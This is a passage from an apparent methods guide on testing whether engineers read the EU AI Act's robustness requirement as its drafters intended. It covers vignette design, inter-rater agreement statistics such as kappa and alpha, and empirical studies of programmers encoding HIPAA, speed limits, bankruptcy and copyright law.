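### What to ask, and what a pilot can catch

Engineers should choose from the same three verdicts as the drafters. They can also rate their confidence from 0 to 100, which helps separate those who hesitated over a borderline case from those who were sure of a reading that the drafters reject. The second group is less likely to ask a lawyer.

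The reason needs only a sentence or two. Without it, a misreading that happens to produce the right answer could go unnoticed. An engineer could reject vignette 6 because she counts manipulation as a robustness problem, as the drafters do, or because she thinks 72% is too low for any lender and hasn't considered the brokers.

At the end, the researcher can borrow a question from the IPCC experiments and ask each engineer for a range: the lowest share of correctly ranked pairs that would still comply under drift, and the highest share that would not. A wide gap means that the engineer finds "appropriate" vague. If two engineers have narrow gaps in different places, each thinks the word is clear, but they disagree about what it means.

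Pilots catch problems that the researcher can't see. Wintle and colleagues showed one group of participants the numbers in a small box that appeared when the reader moved the mouse over a word. In the pilot, only 4 of the 12 people in that group noticed the box, so the researchers added instructions. Even then, fewer than half of that group in the main study said they had used it. In a vignette pilot, the researcher can ask engineers to retell each case in their own words. If they retell vignette 9 without mentioning the staff, the fallback needs to be more prominent.

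### When the wording and the purpose disagree

Some engineers will apply the literal wording of a requirement, and others will consider its purpose. Legal philosophers have argued about this since 1958 using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. H. L. A. Hart thought that the wording settles most cases; for example, the rule plainly excludes ordinary cars. Lon Fuller asked whether it also excludes a working army truck mounted as a war memorial, and argued that nobody can apply the rule without considering its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* notes that both men relied on intuitions that a wider audience supposedly shared.

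*An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) tested those intuitions. It began with a restaurant that bans dogs after a customer's dog has jumped, run around and barked. The owner's stated aim is to prevent nuisance to customers. The study asked 272 volunteers, most of them without legal training, whether various visitors broke the rule. Almost everyone said that a badly behaved dog broke it, and 90% said the same of a dog so quiet that it could pass for a toy. Only 27% said that a robot dog broke the rule, although participants found it about as bothersome as the badly behaved dog. For a guide dog, the figure was 48%.

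In a second experiment, 200 volunteers judged cases under four rules, including the ban on vehicles. The researchers varied separately whether each case broke the rule's wording and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. Both influenced the verdicts, but the wording had more effect. Later experiments varied how people made the judgement. Participants who answered spontaneously gave more weight to moral considerations, and those encouraged to analyse kept closer to the text.

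These were everyday rules and the volunteers were not engineers, so the balance between wording and purpose may be different for Article 15, but the same method can measure it. In one vignette, the provider has a written fallback plan, but the staff approve all the applications that reach them without reading any. This arguably satisfies the words about backup plans but defeats their purpose. In another, the provider emails its accuracy figures to its only customer and leaves them out of the instructions for use. The email informs the customer, but the omission breaks paragraph 3. If the drafters accept the email and the engineers don't, the engineers are reading the text more literally than the drafters meant it.

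The experiments on spontaneous judgement also suggest controlling how long people have to answer. Drafters who answer in writing, with the negotiating file open and several days to think, may stick closer to the text than engineers who click through 12 vignettes over lunch. That difference would look like low fidelity even if both groups understood the words the same way. Both groups should have the same amount of time for the first round, and the main comparison should use the drafters' first answers.

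Sympathy can have a similar effect. Katz, of Bar-Ilan University, ran two experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners. Sympathy for one side biased participants' decisions, though less when they were told to follow the law's plain meaning than when they were told to consider the legislature's intention or policy. A vignette about a struggling start-up or a single mother whose application was refused may therefore measure compassion as well as interpretation. The bank and its applicants should be described as blandly as possible, unless the researcher deliberately varies them.

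### Which engineers to ask

The most important people to recruit are those whose interpretation of a requirement ends up in the product, and job titles are a poor guide to who they are. Of the seven practitioners Lawo and colleagues interviewed, one was a lead AI engineer, and most of the others were managers or advisers. It is better to ask each company who set the pass mark for its last release, and to recruit that person along with whoever wrote the test and whoever could have blocked the release.

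Four characteristics are worth recording, because each could change the answers:

- **Role.** Machine-learning, security and operations engineers may each favour the disturbance they deal with at work, as in the example of the three engineers.
- **Seniority.** A junior engineer may apply a textbook definition, while a senior one may remember what an auditor once accepted.
- **Employer.** A company of 20 people and one of 100,000 have different products and different amounts to lose from a fine.
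- **Access to lawyers.** In a large company, an engineer can often ask someone what "appropriate" means. The engineer in the German interviews thought that many programmers have no overview of the Act and don't know where to find information.

The researcher should test the effect of access to lawyers separately, by having engineers answer first alone and then again after consulting whomever they would normally consult. If the second answers are much closer to the drafters', the text is usable only with help, which puts small companies at a disadvantage. The researcher should also ask the engineers whether they have served on a standards committee for the Act, and count those who have as drafters.

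Recruitment will be hard. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 50 people to get eight interviews, partly through personal contacts and recommendations. People who agree to discuss the AI Act probably know more about it than those who decline, so a study of volunteers is likely to overstate fidelity. Eight people are enough to collect readings but far too few to estimate how common each one is. If half of a random sample of eight say that a system complies, the margin of error is roughly 35 percentage points either way. The margin falls to 14 points with 50 engineers and 7 with 200. A comparison between junior and senior engineers needs samples of that size in each group.

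Engineers' opinions about regulation could also influence their answers. *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) describes a US survey in which people's readings of the IPCC's probability words were associated with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Putting numbers in the text helped regardless of those views. Engineers who think the AI Act is overregulation may likewise set a lower bar for "appropriate", so a study should ask for their opinion of the Act, but only after the last vignette.

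### Answers for show and missing facts

An engineer who knows that someone is checking her understanding of the law may apply it more strictly in the survey than she does at work. She might reject a model at 77.6% in the survey but release a similar one at work. She may instead answer more leniently if a vignette resembles her employer's product, since a written "does not comply" could be awkward for the company later.

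The researcher can reduce both pressures by running the study from outside the company, keeping names out of the data and promising to give employers only combined results. The vignettes should describe a fictional firm. The researcher can also ask what most engineers in a similar job would decide, because people may be franker about their colleagues than about themselves. These answers need to be read with caution, since an engineer may project her own view onto her colleagues, as in Solan and colleagues' work on false consensus. None of these methods shows what she does under a deadline, which is a reason to add building tasks.

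Short vignettes also leave out facts the engineer could look up at work, such as what is in the logs or how long the brokers had been active before anyone noticed. When she answers "can't decide", the form should ask whether she lacks a fact or has all the facts and still doesn't know how to apply the requirement. Only the second answer is evidence that the requirement is vague. If several engineers in the pilot ask for the same fact, the researcher should add it to every vignette.

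The product described in the vignettes may also affect how engineers read a requirement. In the first IPCC experiment, participants gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about extreme temperatures than in one about sea level, although the key gives the word a single meaning. Engineers might similarly accept a 10% loss in a credit scorer and reject it in an exam grader. Both answers could be right under Article 15, because the appropriate level depends on what the system is for. Giving the engineers and the drafters versions of vignettes 3, 6, 8 and 11 rewritten for an exam grader would show whether the two groups adjust in the same way.

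## Scoring agreement among engineers and with the drafters

Once engineers and drafters have judged the same vignettes, the researcher can compare the engineers with each other to measure convergence, and with the drafters' reference reading to measure fidelity. The simplest score for either is percent agreement, the share of cases on which two readers give the same verdict. This score can be high even when the readers agree mostly by chance. Two engineers who each pass 90% of systems at random will agree 82% of the time, because both pass 81% and both reject 1%.

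### The measures and their formulas

Most other measures subtract the agreement that chance would produce. In this table, *A* is the observed agreement, *E* the agreement expected by chance, and *D* and *Dₑ* are the observed and expected disagreement.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | *A* = matching verdicts / all verdicts compared | How often do two readers agree? |
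| Cohen's kappa | (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*) | Do two readers agree more often than their separate pass rates would produce? |
| Fleiss' kappa | The same, with *A* as the share of agreeing pairs of readers | Does a whole group agree more often than chance? |
| Weighted kappa | 1 − *D* / *Dₑ*, with near misses counted in part | How far apart are two readers on an ordered scale? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − *D* / *Dₑ*, for any number of readers | Does a group agree beyond chance when some answers are missing or lie on a scale? |
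| Sensitivity | Systems both pass / systems the drafters pass | How many compliant systems does the engineer recognise? |
| Specificity | Systems both reject / systems the drafters reject | How many non-compliant systems does she catch? |

Cohen's and Fleiss' kappas differ in how they calculate chance agreement. For Cohen's, the researcher multiplies the share of cases where one reader gave each answer by the other reader's share for that answer, then adds up the products (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). For Fleiss', the researcher pools all the readers' answers, squares the overall share of each answer and adds up the squares. Agreement on a single case is the share of pairs of readers who gave the same answer. If four of five engineers pass a system, 6 of the 10 pairs match, or 60%.

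Weighted kappa suits ordered answers, and the engineers' three verdicts are ordered if "can't decide" means that the case is borderline. Suppose two engineers agree on 9 of the 12 credit-scorer vignettes, and on the other three one of them can't decide. The first passes six, rejects four and is undecided on two; the second passes four, rejects five and is undecided on three. Ordinary kappa is 0.62. Weighted kappa is 0.74 if "can't decide" against either of the other verdicts counts as half a disagreement. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, also describes quadratic weights, which would count it as a quarter. The researcher should choose the weights before seeing any answers.

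When an engineer can't decide because she lacks a fact, the researcher should treat her answer as missing, not as a middle answer. Krippendorff's alpha is useful here because it needs only two answers per case. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated ratings and deleted some at random. With complete data, alpha and Fleiss' kappa were almost identical. With half the answers missing, alpha was still accurate, but Fleiss' kappa, for which they had to drop every incomplete case, was off by more than 20%. Engineers' missing answers may not be random, though, because they may skip the hardest vignettes, and no formula can correct for that.

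### When almost every system complies

Suppose two engineers judge 100 systems. Both pass the same 90, and each passes five of the remaining ten that the other rejects.

| | Second engineer passes | Second engineer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **First engineer passes** | 90 | 5 |
| **First engineer rejects** | 5 | 0 |

If two engineers agree on 90 of 100 systems and each passes 95, the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5%. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. If they had instead both passed 45 systems and both rejected 45, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would have been 0.80.

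Kappa can be low even when two readers agree on most items, which statisticians call the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms reported on social media, kappa was zero on some tasks where one annotator had given every item the same label, although the two annotators agreed on most items. If one reader passes everything, the observed agreement and the chance agreement both equal the other reader's pass rate, so kappa is zero.

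Some statisticians would replace kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, compared several alternatives on 14 tables, including the one above. One alternative is Gwet's AC1, in which chance agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the readers' average pass rate. Chance agreement for this table is 9.5%, which makes AC1 0.89. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which comes to about 0.90.

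For a safety requirement, these high scores are more misleading than the low kappa. The two engineers rejected ten systems between them but never the same one, so their answers give no evidence that they share an idea of what a violation looks like. A study should report all four counts and give the agreement on passes and on rejections separately. Agreement on passes is twice the number of joint passes divided by all the passes either engineer gave, which is 180 / 190, or 95%. Agreement on rejections is 0 / 10, or 0%. Percent agreement and kappa can go next to these two figures. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) likewise reports raw agreement beside alpha and kappa, because labels in safety evaluations are often lopsided.

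According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, kappa tends to be low despite high agreement once one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases. A researcher who writes her own vignettes can avoid most of this problem by aiming for a set in which the drafters pass between 40% and 60%. The resulting kappa describes that balanced set, but engineers at work may see far fewer violations.

### Thirty-two students and a health-privacy rule

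The best-documented test of how software engineers judge requirements against a legal text comes from health care. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Legal Implementation Readiness Decisions*, Massey, Smith and colleagues (2011) gave 32 graduate students in computer science the technical safeguards section of the HIPAA rules and 31 requirements for iTrust, an open-source patient records system. They asked the students whether each requirement was "legally implementation ready", meaning that it met or exceeded its legal obligations. The students had attended lectures on requirements and compliance but had never made such a judgement. Each worked alone for up to 45 minutes, with a glossary and a list linking each requirement to the relevant paragraphs of the rules.

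Three experts, one of them with a law degree, judged the same items independently and then resolved their differences using Wideband Delphi. One item required iTrust to log each new employee account and the administrator who created it. Two experts passed it, but the third persuaded them that the rule's broad wording about recording activity also covers failed attempts to create an account. They debated longer over an item that required iTrust to email patients whenever someone printed an emergency report on them, because they were unsure whether an email counts as a mechanism that "records or examines activity". They decided that it does not, but passed the item because it breaks no obligation and another requirement already covers the log.

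The students barely agreed with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.079, against 0.517 for the experts before discussion. (The experts' figure is probably a little too high. They were unanimous on 19 items and split two to one on 12, so on average 74% of pairs agreed. With two possible answers chance agreement is at least 50%, which caps kappa at 0.48. The gap between the groups remains large.)

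To measure fidelity, the researchers took the students' majority verdict on each item and compared it with the experts' final one. Sensitivity was 0.875 and specificity 0.20. With 31 items, only one set of whole numbers fits both figures:

| | Experts: ready | Experts: not ready | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students' majority: ready** | 14 | 12 | 26 |
| **Students' majority: not ready** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
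| **Total** | 16 | 15 | 31 |

The majority matched the experts on 17 of 31 items, or 54.8%. Chance agreement is (16 × 26 + 15 × 5) / 31², or 51.1%. Cohen's kappa is therefore 36 / 470, or 0.0766, which the paper reports as 0.076.

The students' serious errors were the 12 unready items they passed. In a company, those requirements would have gone to the programmers with legal defects that nobody was looking for. The students' majority matched the experts on 17 of the 31 items, one more than someone would have matched by passing every item without reading it.

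The participants were students, and the researchers didn't ask how much industry experience they had. The experts were three of the paper's authors, who had worked together on this concept. None had built a commercial health-records system. They also hadn't written HIPAA, so the study measures how closely the students matched an expert reading, not the drafters' own. When a student asked what the rule means by "addressable", the researchers gave a slightly wrong answer. The researchers chose a technical section that they expected engineers to find relatively easy, and predicted less agreement on more legalistic texts. Agreement may also be lower for "appropriate robustness", but nobody has tested this, and the study's scores do not apply to the AI Act.

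### The replication and the group discussion

Massey's team repeated the test with 34 other students in the autumn of 2011, and kappa among them was 0.114, again close to chance. The team then had a third group discuss the items. Massey's dissertation, *Legal Requirements Metrics for Compliance Analysis*, describes both cases, and *Evaluating Legal Implementation Readiness Decision-making* (Massey, Otto and Antón, 2015) presents them together with the original test.

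The team also looked for the number of votes at which the group's verdict would best match the experts'. The counts in this table follow from the published scores:

| How the group decided | Ready items passed, of 16 | Unready items rejected, of 15 | Agreement with experts | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, simple majority | 14 | 3 | 54.8% | 0.08 |
| First group, best cut-off (20 of 32 votes) | 10 | 11 | 67.7% | 0.36 |
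| Second group, simple majority | 15 | 5 | 64.5% | 0.28 |
| Second group, best cut-off (19 of 34 votes) | 14 | 8 | 71.0% | 0.41 |
| Third group, after discussion | 5 | 12 | 54.8% | 0.11 |

Requiring 20 votes instead of 17 cut the first group's dangerous errors from 12 to 4. Many unready items must have had thin majorities. Reporting only the majority verdict would hide this. But the team chose these cut-offs after seeing which ones fitted the experts' answers, so they would probably work less well on new items.

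The third group consisted of 14 students on a more advanced course, several of whom had jobs as software engineers. They judged the items at home and then discussed them for about 75 minutes. Afterwards they matched the experts on 17 of 31 items, the same number as the first group's majority, but they mostly made the opposite error, sending back 11 ready items and letting through only 3 unready ones. Percent agreement does not distinguish between these errors, although letting through unready items can lead to defects and sending back ready ones can lead to needless rework.

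The format may have encouraged this caution. An item counted as ready only if everyone voted for it, and after the first vote the moderator asked someone who had rejected the item to explain why. The unanimity rule by itself made little difference, since a majority vote would have changed the result for only one of the seven items on which the students failed to agree.

Before the discussion, this group's Fleiss' kappa was 0.252, about three times the first group's, but its members' average kappa with the experts was 0.044, compared with 0.110 in the first group. This shows that real readers can agree more with each other while agreeing less with experts, but the group was small, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

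### Strictness and different readings

An engineer can depart from the drafters because she applies a stricter standard throughout or because she disagrees about particular cases. Counting the disagreements in each direction gives a first indication of which. Let *b* be the number of systems that the drafters pass and she rejects, and *c* the number that they reject and she passes. The difference between *b* and *c* is the part of the disagreement explained by her different overall pass rate. The remainder, twice the smaller number, consists of errors in opposite directions, which a change of standard could not produce.

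For the first group of students, *b* is 2 and *c* is 12. Leniency accounts for 10 of the 14 mismatches, and the other 4 are errors in opposite directions. After the group discussion, *b* is 11 and *c* is 3, so strictness accounts for 8 of the 14 mismatches.

Kappa is a poor measure of whether readers are equally strict. Shankar and Bangdiwala give two tables with 60% agreement. In one, the readers' pass rates are 60% and 70%, and Cohen's kappa is 0.13. In the other, the rates are 60% and 30%, and kappa is higher, at 0.26, because readers with such different pass rates would agree less often by chance. Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from the pooled pass rate, so a gap between the readers' rates doesn't raise it. The 2011 paper reports 0.076 as Fleiss' kappa, but Fleiss' formula gives a lower value for the same table, −0.03, because the students passed 26 items and the experts passed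 16.

An engineer's pass rate can differ from the drafters' because she interprets the requirement differently, not only because she is stricter or more lenient. For example, an engineer who thinks robustness doesn't cover manipulation will pass more of the credit-scorer vignettes than the drafters do. She will look lenient, but all the extra passes will involve brokers. The researcher should therefore check whether she ranks the cases in the same order as the drafters. She is stricter if the order matches but she stops passing cases sooner, while a different order probably means she is judging by other criteria.

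With many readers, a statistical model can do this for the whole group. Each engineer rates every vignette from 0 (clearly fails) to 100 (clearly complies), and the model splits each rating into an overall average, an effect of the vignette, an effect of the reader and a remainder. The reader effect is her general strictness. The remainder includes her disagreement about that particular case, along with carelessness and noise. Two versions of the intraclass correlation then summarise the result, where *V* stands for the variance of each part:

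- **Absolute agreement:** *V*(vignette) / (*V*(vignette) + *V*(reader) + *V*(remainder))
- **Consistency:** *V*(vignette) / (*V*(vignette) + *V*(remainder))

If vignettes account for 60% of the variance in scores, readers for 20% and the remainder for 20%, absolute agreement is 0.60 and consistency is 0.75. The gap comes from differences in how strict readers are, which a published threshold might reduce. If readers accounted for almost none of the variance and the remainder for 40%, both measures would be about 0.60, and a threshold would help little. For yes-or-no verdicts, a logistic model with the same reader and vignette effects gives a similar breakdown of the variance.

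### Intervals, readers and cases

Every score needs a confidence interval, because another sample of engineers or vignettes would have produced a different number. The students' specificity of 20% is based on 15 items, and its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 45%. Even at the upper end, the students would miss more than half of the unready requirements. The kappa of 0.08 has an interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.4, so the p-value below 0.0001 that the paper reports with it cannot be right for this table.

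Researchers usually use the bootstrap to calculate a 95% confidence interval for kappa or alpha among many readers. They draw cases at random from their data, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, and recalculate the score. They repeat this a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. In Zapf and colleagues' simulations, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while those from the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa often missed it.

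She should draw readers as well as cases. A lenient engineer is lenient on all 12 vignettes, so her answers are not 12 independent pieces of evidence. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect on 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. They simulated comparisons between a model that matched the human ratings and a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when they followed each rater across conversations and 0.019 when they did not. Ignoring people's habits made the evidence look stronger than it was. (When scoring convergence, the researcher must also leave out pairs in which an engineer drawn twice would be compared with herself.)

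Resampling the vignettes estimates how the score might change with other vignettes of the same kind. That estimate is hard to justify if the researcher hand-picked 12 vignettes to cover particular readings. She can keep the vignettes fixed and resample only the engineers, but the result then applies only to those 12.

The number of cases depends on how precise the score must be. For two readers and yes-or-no verdicts, the margin of error of kappa is approximately:

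1.96 × √(*A*(1 − *A*)) / ((1 − *E*) × √*N*)

where *N* is the number of cases. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* works through an expected kappa of 0.70 with evenly split verdicts, and finds that a margin of 0.05 takes 784 cases. By the same formula, a margin of 0.1 takes 196 and a margin of 0.2 takes 49. Lopsided verdicts raise the number. The researchers behind *Inter-rater agreement of CDC criteria and ASEPSIS score*, who expected about 90% of surgical wounds to be free of infection, calculated that they needed 102 patients to estimate a kappa of 0.5 to within 0.2, even with three raters.

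Estimating specificity with a margin of error of 10 percentage points takes about 60 non-compliant cases if the true figure is around 80%. Adding engineers makes the average for the existing vignettes more precise, but it cannot show how engineers would judge other cases.

Engineers are unlikely to judge 200 vignettes carefully, so a larger study should give each engineer only some of them. For example, it could use 96 vignettes covering several requirements and give each of 80 engineers a random 24. Each vignette would then get about 20 verdicts, and alpha can still be calculated when verdicts are missing. The drafters would have to judge all 96, which would take a full working day at five minutes each. For a first study, the 12 credit-scorer vignettes and 50 engineers are enough, as long as it reports the verdicts on each vignette and doesn't use a single kappa to judge Article 15 as a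 whole.

### Why "moderate" is not a pass mark

Researchers often describe kappa values in words using a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. *Femoral fracture classification in the Swedish Fracture Register* reproduces the scale, which labels agreement "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes values above 0.6 as generally acceptable. James notes that such thresholds are not universally accepted, and Zapf and colleagues warn against general cut-offs because the scores depend heavily on how common each answer is.

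The label can also change with the formula. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder scored 0.565 ("moderate") by kappa and 0.757 ("substantial") by AC1 on the same diagnoses. The two engineers who never rejected the same system would be "poor" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the Landis and Koch labels to AC1.

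The drafters' agreement with each other is a better benchmark for kappa, as it is for percent agreement. If the drafters reach a kappa of 0.5 before discussion, as the HIPAA experts roughly did, then 0.5 between engineers and drafters is a good result, but 0.1 is not.

A pass mark should also depend on the harm each error does. Rejecting a compliant credit scorer delays a product, while passing a non-compliant one may lead to thousands of wrong loan decisions. A regulator could decide, before collecting any answers, that a requirement is clear enough to enforce if engineers reject at least 90% of the systems that every drafter rejects and pass at least 70% of those that every drafter passes. The thresholds are debatable, but an engineer, a lawyer and a minister could all understand this rule, whereas some of them would not know how to interpret a kappa of 0.6.

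## Watching what engineers build and declare

A vignette study records an engineer's verdict on a finished system. An engineer who writes a compliance check herself has to settle details that nobody asked her about, perhaps without noticing. For example, any programmer will agree that a car doing 60 miles an hour in a 50 zone is breaking the limit. But a programmer writing the software that issues the tickets must also decide whether ten minutes at that speed is one offence or, with a reading every second, 600.

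### Fifty-two programs for one commute

*Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti that two of them presented in 2013, describes an experiment with 52 programmers. Each wrote software to find speeding violations in the same driving data and issue mock tickets, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). They had two weeks, speed data from the onboard computer of a Toyota Prius, and a second dataset with the speed limits. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, adds that the drive was an hour-long commute and that the students did not collaborate.

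One group had to apply the letter of the law and another its intent. A third received a written specification, checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer, and a spoken briefing on it.

The number of tickets varied from program to program, although everyone had exact figures for the speed and the limit. Neither Ars Technica nor Robohub gives the totals for each group, but between them they describe two choices that drove the differences: how far over the limit a driver may go before getting a ticket, and whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence. To see how much these choices can matter, suppose a car records its speed once a second and exceeds the limit on three stretches of road, by 3 mph for 40 seconds, by 7 mph for 200 seconds and by 12 mph for 60 seconds.

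| | No tolerance | 5 mph tolerance | 10 mph tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket per reading | 300 tickets | 260 tickets | 60 tickets |
| One ticket per stretch | 3 tickets | 2 tickets | 1 ticket |

The counting method matters much more here than the tolerance, but a researcher writing a questionnaire would probably think of the tolerance first.

Some of the students who followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software, all but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in an exemption for herself. A program therefore shows only how the programmer carried out the instructions, and is poor evidence of what the programmer thinks the law should require.

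The paper recommends that legislators or law enforcement bodies write a software specification and test it rigorously, so that programmers don't make these decisions for them. For the AI Act, the technical standards on accuracy and robustness would provide much of that specification. A speed limit is far more precise than "an appropriate level of robustness", so engineers who implement Article 15 probably have more room to differ than the students did, unless their companies make them ask a lawyer first.

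### How to run a building task

A researcher could adapt the method to Article 15 by asking teams to write a release check for the credit scorer. The check takes the model and its test data, and returns "complies" or "does not comply". The steps are:

1. Give every team the same legal text, the same model and the same amount of time. Specify the format of the output, but not what to test.
2. Keep the teams apart, and record their searches, their discussions and successive versions of the code. If they use AI coding assistants, save the prompts too.
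3. Before anyone sees how the programs perform, ask each engineer to judge the test inputs by hand.
4. Run every program on the same inputs, which the teams have not seen while coding.
5. Compare the outputs case by case, and trace each difference to the code that causes it.
6. Interview the teams about each of those choices. Ask what they relied on, whether they considered an alternative, and whether the output is what they intended.

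The researcher can turn the 12 credit-scorer vignettes into test inputs. For the one about brokers, the researcher supplies 1,000 applications with split debts instead of a sentence describing them. The drafters have already judged these cases, so the researcher can score the programs against the same reference reading.

A building task can reveal omissions that a vignette hides. An engineer who reads a vignette about brokers learns from it that manipulation is a possible problem. A team that has to decide for itself what to test may never think of manipulation, and its program will then pass the model because the loss on ordinary applications is small.

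### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy provision

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, came close to this procedure with a section of the US Bankruptcy Code that lists debts bankruptcy does not cancel. The excerpt covered debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and student loans, with an exception for student loans whose repayment would cause "undue hardship". It is undisputed that courts assess each debt separately, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan may escape the loan but will still owe the child support.

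Fifteen teams had up to five hours to build a web page that asks a user about her debts and predicts whether the section applies. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had professional legal experience. The researchers recorded the screens and conversations, saved the code every 30 seconds, and tested each finished web page on imaginary debtors.

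| What the tool did | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a legal expert (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Advised correctly on every type of debt | 1 | 1 |
| Left the user to interpret "undue hardship" | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Treated all student loans as impossible to cancel | 1 | 0 |
| Made the courts' tests for hardship stricter | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

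Only two of the 15 tools handled the undisputed part correctly. Several computer science teams concluded that a fraudster could escape her debts by taking out a student loan. One participant said this "doesn't seem right", but thought it was what the text said. Others believed that anyone who had ever paid child support was ineligible for bankruptcy, so their tools never asked such users about student loans.

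The law students mostly understood the provision and made no mistakes when they talked about the law directly, so they would probably have scored well on vignettes. Errors and gaps appeared when they turned their knowledge into outlines and flowcharts for their partners. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt, and some outlines did not specify how to handle a user with several debts. The programmers treated these documents as final. When one law student noticed that the tool was skipping a question, his partner replied that any problem was "with the questions" in the outline, and the team changed nothing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

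In the one mixed team that succeeded, by contrast, the law student asked what each program file did and ended up writing instructions in the "if" and "else" form that programmers use. This suggests that having a lawyer explain the AI Act to a company's engineers may not be enough, and that someone also has to check the release test against cases whose answers the lawyer knows.

None of the nine computer science teams recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Three found the Brunner standard, the test that most US federal circuits use, and still left it out. The mixed teams all saw that the phrase was ambiguous, but five of them replaced it with a stricter test that a computer could apply. Under Brunner, a debtor must show that she could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living if she had to repay. Many of the law students substituted the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled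 loans for people above it. One team asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, although courts have allowed debtors enough to keep a pet or watch television.

An engineer who knows that "appropriate" is vague might do the same with Article 15 and choose whichever measure her software already calculates. That measure won't necessarily be stricter, though, because a convenient robustness benchmark might cover only drift.

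The builders' confidence did not indicate how good their tools were. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 would have put their tool on a website that gives legal advice to the public, and 15 would have let court clerks record its output as the official outcome of a case. Four of the six law students agreed to the first use, and none agreed to the second. Asking engineers in a survey whether they have implemented a requirement correctly will therefore reveal little about whether they followed the drafters' intent.

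### When different code means the same thing

Comparing the text of the programs can mislead, though it would be easier than running them. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to translate parts of Australia's Copyright Act into a formal language. A coder using this language first defines yes-or-no statements, such as "the purpose is research or study", then connects them with if-then rules.

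In the first week, the three worked alone on exceptions to copyright infringement. In the second, they spent two hours agreeing on key statements and then separately encoded different sections. The researchers measured the similarity of two coders as follows:

similarity = 2*S* / (*A* + *B*)

*A* and *B* are the numbers of statements that the two coders wrote, and *S* is the number they share. This measure, the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, works the same way for rules. The team calculated it on the code as written, then again after tidying the names, for example by removing words like "the" and putting verbs in the present tense.

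| Average similarity | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Statements, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Statements, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

Tidying alone raised the first week's similarity for statements from 4% to 40%, so much of the original difference was only in the names. The meeting also seems to have helped, but people who agree on a list of names will share more names, and some of the improvement may come from the change of sections. The rules, which contain more of the legal reasoning, remained less than 40% similar.

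The level of detail also affects the score. In the first week, one coder wrote 60 statements and another wrote 106. Even if all 60 had appeared in the longer list, their similarity would have been only 120 / 166, or 72%. One coder treated "research or study" as a single statement, and the other split it into eight.

Some differences of this kind are harmless. A rule that says "if A or B, then C" has the same effect as two rules, one for A and one for B. Other differences change the law's meaning. For example, the Act lists matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether a use of a work is fair, which makes considering them an obligation, but only two of the three coders wrote them as obligations. Both kinds of difference lower the similarity score, so it measures how similarly the coders wrote their rules better than it measures whether the rules mean the same thing. Running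 every version on the same copyright disputes would distinguish the two kinds, but Witt and colleagues did only preliminary tests of this sort.

*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), a follow-up, tried to remove the harmless differences by hand. Eight law students in Dhaka learned a fixed procedure for turning sentences into statements, then encoded mostly the same sections in two groups of four. While the researchers monitored them, the groups' rules were 87% similar as written and 97% similar after the researchers matched rules that differed only in wording. When the groups worked unmonitored on other sections, the figures fell to 18% and 38%. Wording therefore cannot explain most of the remaining difference. The high scores under monitoring may partly reflect the researchers' help, which engineers at work would not have.

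### Telling a misreading from a bug

When an engineer's program passes a system that the drafters reject, she may have misread the text, made a programming mistake or run out of time. Only a misreading is a reason to rewrite the requirement. The verdicts she reached by hand in step 3 of the procedure help distinguish these causes.

| Her verdict by hand | Her program's output | Drafters' verdict | Likely explanation |
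|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Complies | Does not comply | She reads the requirement differently |
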